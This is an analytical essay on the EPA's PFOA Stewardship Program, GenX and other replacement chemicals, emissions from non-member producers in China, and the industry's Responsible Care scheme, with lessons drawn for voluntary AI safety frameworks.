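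In January 2006 the EPA invited eight companies to join a voluntary Stewardship Program: Arkema, Asahi, Ciba (later part of BASF), Clariant, Daikin, DuPont, 3M/Dyneon and Solvay Solexis. All eight accepted by 1 March. In the invitation, reproduced in *2010/15 PFOA Stewardship Program*, the EPA asked each company to cut factory emissions of PFOA and the amount left in products by 95% from 2000 levels by 2010, and to commit to "working toward the elimination" of both by 2015.

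The programme covered PFOA, chemicals that break down into it, and similar chemicals with nine or more carbons, but not similar chemicals with shorter chains. It included the companies' factories and products around the world. Companies published their progress every year as percentages and gave the EPA confidential details.

The table shows some of the largest emissions, using EPA's *PFOA Stewardship Program Baseline Year Summary Report* and the later progress reports.

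| Emissions from factories | Baseline | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, United States | 49,400 kg | 319 kg | 90 kg |
| DuPont, other countries | 19,500 kg | 755 kg | 45 kg |
| 3M/Dyneon, other countries | 14,400 kg | 0 | 0 |
| Asahi, other countries | 9,865 kg | 369 kg | 20 kg |
| Asahi, chemicals that break down into PFOA, other countries | 3,954 kg | 1,122 kg | 0 |

Not every company met the 2010 target. In a press release reposted in Thomasnet's *Voluntary Effort Makes Progress in Reducing LCPFCs*, the EPA named four that had: Daikin, DuPont, 3M/Dyneon and Solvay Solexis. EPA (2016) shows that Arkema had cut its US emissions by 83%, and that BASF's non-US figure for chemicals that break down into PFOA had roughly doubled. Arkema had reached only 91% by 2013, according to EPA's *2010/2015 PFOA Stewardship Program*.

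EPA's *Fact Sheet* says only that all eight companies "state that they met" the goals. Some of the final reports contain little that can be checked. In the tables from EPA (2017), Asahi and Daikin report reductions of 100%, while Arkema's entry gives no figures and states only that the company met the goals. ITRC's *PFAS Reductions and Alternative PFAS Formulations*, guidance from a coalition of state regulators, reports that all eight met the 95% target by 2010, but EPA's tables contradict this.

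The reduction also can't all be attributed to the programme. 3M had announced in 2000 that it would stop making this type of chemical, and both 3M and DuPont told the EPA in 2006 about cuts they had already made. DuPont was also under legal pressure. A month before the invitation, it had agreed to a $16.5 million settlement over claims that it had withheld information about PFOA's risks. Similarly, not all of the reduction under the EPA's earlier 33/50 programme can be attributed to that programme.

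Even so, the fall in emissions was large, and independent government surveys are consistent with it. They found that the average level of PFOA in Americans' blood fell by more than 70% between 1999–2000 and 2017–2018. 3M's earlier withdrawal probably caused much of that decline, but the decline would be hard to explain if the companies had invented their reductions.

This programme was easier to run than a voluntary AI framework because it had only eight members and specified the chemicals, a quantity in kilograms and two dates. Outsiders could also sample a river near a factory, but they cannot test an AI model that a developer keeps inside the company.

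### Replacement chemicals

To meet the goals, most of the companies stopped making and importing long-chain PFAS and switched to alternatives, and others left the PFAS business. By early 2012 the companies had developed more than 150 replacement chemicals, some of which were also PFAS. *Perfluoroalkyl and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances in the Environment*, a 2011 review, reports that levels of a four-carbon relative of PFOA were rising in water and air, most likely because of the switch to shorter chains.

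DuPont replaced PFOA in making fluoropolymers with a technology called GenX, and people now use that name for its main chemical, HFPO-DA. The EPA reviewed HFPO-DA as a new chemical and in 2009 ordered DuPont to capture or destroy 99% of what its GenX production would otherwise release. Sun and colleagues reported in 2016 that river water at a drinking-water intake downstream of DuPont's factory in North Carolina contained an average of 631 nanograms of HFPO-DA per litre. Chemours, which had taken over the factory from DuPont, told officials that the chemical came from another process, which had produced it as a by-product since 1980. The order did not cover by-products, so it limited releases of HFPO-DA from GenX production but not releases of the same chemical from the older process.

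European factories made similar switches. *HFPO-DA and Other PFAS in Air Downwind of a Fluoropolymer Production Plant* reports that GenX fully replaced PFOA at a Dutch plant in 2012. Asahi switched to a different substitute at its British plant, which had released about 145 tonnes of PFOA by 2012. The plant now releases about 800 kg of the substitute into the local river each year, according to *Perfluoro(2-ethoxy-2-fluoroethoxy)-acetic Acid and Other Target and Suspect PFAS*.

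The phase-out of PFOA still had some benefit after companies switched to replacements such as GenX. GenX leaves the human body within days or weeks, while PFOA takes years. When the EPA set drinking-water rules in 2024, its health goal was zero for PFOA and 10 nanograms per litre for GenX. But GenX is also extremely persistent in the environment, and companies adopted it when far less research existed on it than on PFOA. In 2025 the EPA announced plans to withdraw the limit for GenX and keep the one for PFOA.

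The variety of chemicals also makes the pollution harder to track. *Global Inventory of Fluoropolymer Production Plants and Their Associated PFAS Environmental Contamination* counts 52 operating plants in 11 countries. Researchers have published measurements for only 12 of them, where they found at least 236 different PFAS.

This was mostly a coverage gap rather than arbitrage, because the EPA wanted companies to find replacements, and most replacements were different substances, not renamed old ones. The programme's weakness was that it measured success by the elimination of the listed chemicals, so a company got the same credit for a troublesome replacement as for a harmless one.

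Kaplan's forecast about limits on pretraining loss follows the same pattern, because a developer could meet the limit and still end up with a more dangerous model. A developer can run the old model's danger tests on its replacement within days or weeks, while some harm from a chemical takes decades to appear. This speed helps only if the framework requires the tests for any replacement, including one the developer calls a minor version.

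### Production by companies that had not joined

The eight members reportedly made or processed most of the chemicals the programme covered. But the EPA still warns in its fact sheet that other companies may make, import or use PFOA. The largest growth was in China.

*Global emission inventories for C4-C14 perfluoroalkyl carboxylic acid (PFCA) homologues* (2014) estimated worldwide emissions of PFOA and related acids, including shorter-chain ones. Emissions rose until 2002, fell, and rose again by 2012, while the sources shifted from North America, Europe and Japan to Asia, especially China. The members made most of their cuts during the same decade.

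Estimates of China's PFOA emissions vary widely.

| Study | Year | Tonnes emitted | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 2009, the peak | 47.5 | 6.5–173 |
| Meng and colleagues | 2012 | 125 | None |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2016 | 75 | 62–90 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2021 | 0.31 | 0.25–0.37 |

The 2012 estimate in *Life cycle analysis of perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) and its salts in China* (Meng, Lu and colleagues, 2017) is probably too high, because it exceeds the roughly 90 tonnes that China produced that year. The paper suggests that imports may explain part of the difference, and that relying on data from a single factory may have led to an overestimate of emissions. Estimates for recent years conflict more. *Spatiotemporal inventory of PFOS and PFOA in China’s air, water and soil* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that emissions had almost ended by 2021,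 but *Highly Resolved Life Cycle Emissions of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)* (Song, Mei and colleagues, 2026) estimated that emissions to water and air in 2023 were still more than a third of their 2010 level.

DuPont's baseline emissions worldwide were about 69 tonnes. Even the lowest central estimate of China's emissions for 2009 to 2016 was more than two-thirds of that, and the programme had no way to reduce most of those emissions.

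The programme reached members' operations in China. Meng and colleagues estimated that an industrial park in Zibo released 20.9 tonnes of PFOA to water in 2012, while one in Changshu released 9 kg despite its large capacity. They attribute Changshu's low figure to the Stewardship Program's strict requirements. They calculated most of these emissions from production figures and typical losses, so the contrast is approximate. It still suggests that applying a company's commitments worldwide can prevent it from moving its most polluting work abroad.

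It is less clear whether the programme pushed production towards companies outside it. Song and colleagues describe China's expansion in the 2000s as a response to phase-outs elsewhere. But the shift began around 2002, before the programme existed, and China's output of the main fluoropolymer grew about fiftyfold between 1985 and 2010. Much of the growth would probably have happened without the programme, and none of the studies separates out the part the programme may have caused.

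Binding rules eventually covered companies that had not joined the voluntary programme. Countries added PFOA to the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent pollutants, in 2019. In 2020 the EPA required any company to notify it before resuming uses of long-chain PFAS that had ended by 2015. China banned the production and use of PFOA at the end of 2023, according to Song and colleagues. The voluntary programme may have made these rules easier to adopt by showing that factories could operate without PFOA.

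Developers outside an AI framework could undermine it faster than manufacturers outside the PFOA phase-out could undermine that agreement. A Chinese factory needed years to build capacity and had to ship its products, while anyone in the world can download a Chinese open-weight model on the day of its release. Better safeguards produced under a framework would spread just as quickly if outside developers chose to copy them.

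### Responsible Care

Unlike the PFOA programme, which aimed for specific results, the chemical industry's own programme, Responsible Care, aimed to improve how its members managed themselves. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched it in the United States in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the association had to accept a set of principles and six codes of practice on subjects such as pollution prevention and safe plant operation. In the early years they assessed their own progress, and the association relied mainly on persuasion by other members.

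King and Lenox tested the effect of Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on about 3,600 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. American law required facilities above a certain size to report their toxic releases, whether or not their owners belonged to the programme. King and Lenox weighted these releases by toxicity and compared them with the releases they would expect from a facility of the same size in the same industry, so that a firm would not appear cleaner just because it was small.

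Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. Pollution was falling across the industry, so members' progress has to be compared with that of non-members. If members cut their releases from 100 to 60 while non-members cut theirs from 100 to 50, members can truthfully advertise a 40% reduction even though they improved less than non-members.

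Members may still have differed from non-members in ways the study's data did not capture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) addressed this with a statistical method that separates the effect of membership from firms' reasons for joining. Using data from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than similar plants of non-members. This supports the earlier result, though both studies rely on what facilities reported.

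A companion study by the same researchers found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents at a plant by about 69%. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys a company's own property and stops its production, so members had reason to follow the safety codes even when nobody checked, but other people bear most of the harm from routine pollution. This suggests that voluntary AI frameworks may work better against the theft of a model, which hurts its developer, than against misuse that mainly hurts strangers.

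The association later required outside certification, so these results are weak evidence about the programme today. The early version resembles the Seoul commitments, under which several companies remained signatories without publishing a framework. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law required both to report the same figures. No such record exists for AI developers, so a comparable study of them would be difficult.

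### Remedies and how well they would transfer to AI

One remedy for substitution is to regulate a whole class of chemicals. The EPA excludes all PFAS from the low-volume exemption, so a company can't regain the exemption by changing a few atoms. Five European governments went further in 2023 and proposed restricting PFAS in general, with exceptions for some uses.

Regulating PFAS as a class still requires deciding which chemicals belong to it. The broad definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes the active ingredient of the antidepressant Prozac, because its molecule has a carbon atom bonded to three fluorine atoms. The EPA uses narrower definitions. A broad class prevents more harmful substitutions but also covers products that nobody is worried about, and regulators then have to grant exceptions one at a time. An AI framework that covered every model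 from a leading developer would involve the same trade-off, although quick automated tests could clear weak models more cheaply than toxicology can clear a chemical.

REACH addressed the advantage of old products most directly, by requiring companies to register existing chemicals as well as new ones. It gave them up to 11 years, starting mainly with the chemicals in the largest quantities. AI models change too quickly for that timetable, but a framework could easily copy the principle by setting a date after which any model still on offer needs the same assessment as a new one. This would not work for open-weight models that people have already downloaded, just as banning the sale of PFOA did not remove it from rivers.

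Exemptions are harder to tie to hazard for AI models than for chemicals. A chemist can often predict from a molecule's structure that it will hardly break down, before anyone makes it in quantity, so the EPA can refuse an exemption without waiting for tests. An AI developer can't reliably predict a model's dangerous abilities from its size or design, so an exemption for small models would require checking each one before release. The exemption should lapse if later training or new tools made the model more dangerous.
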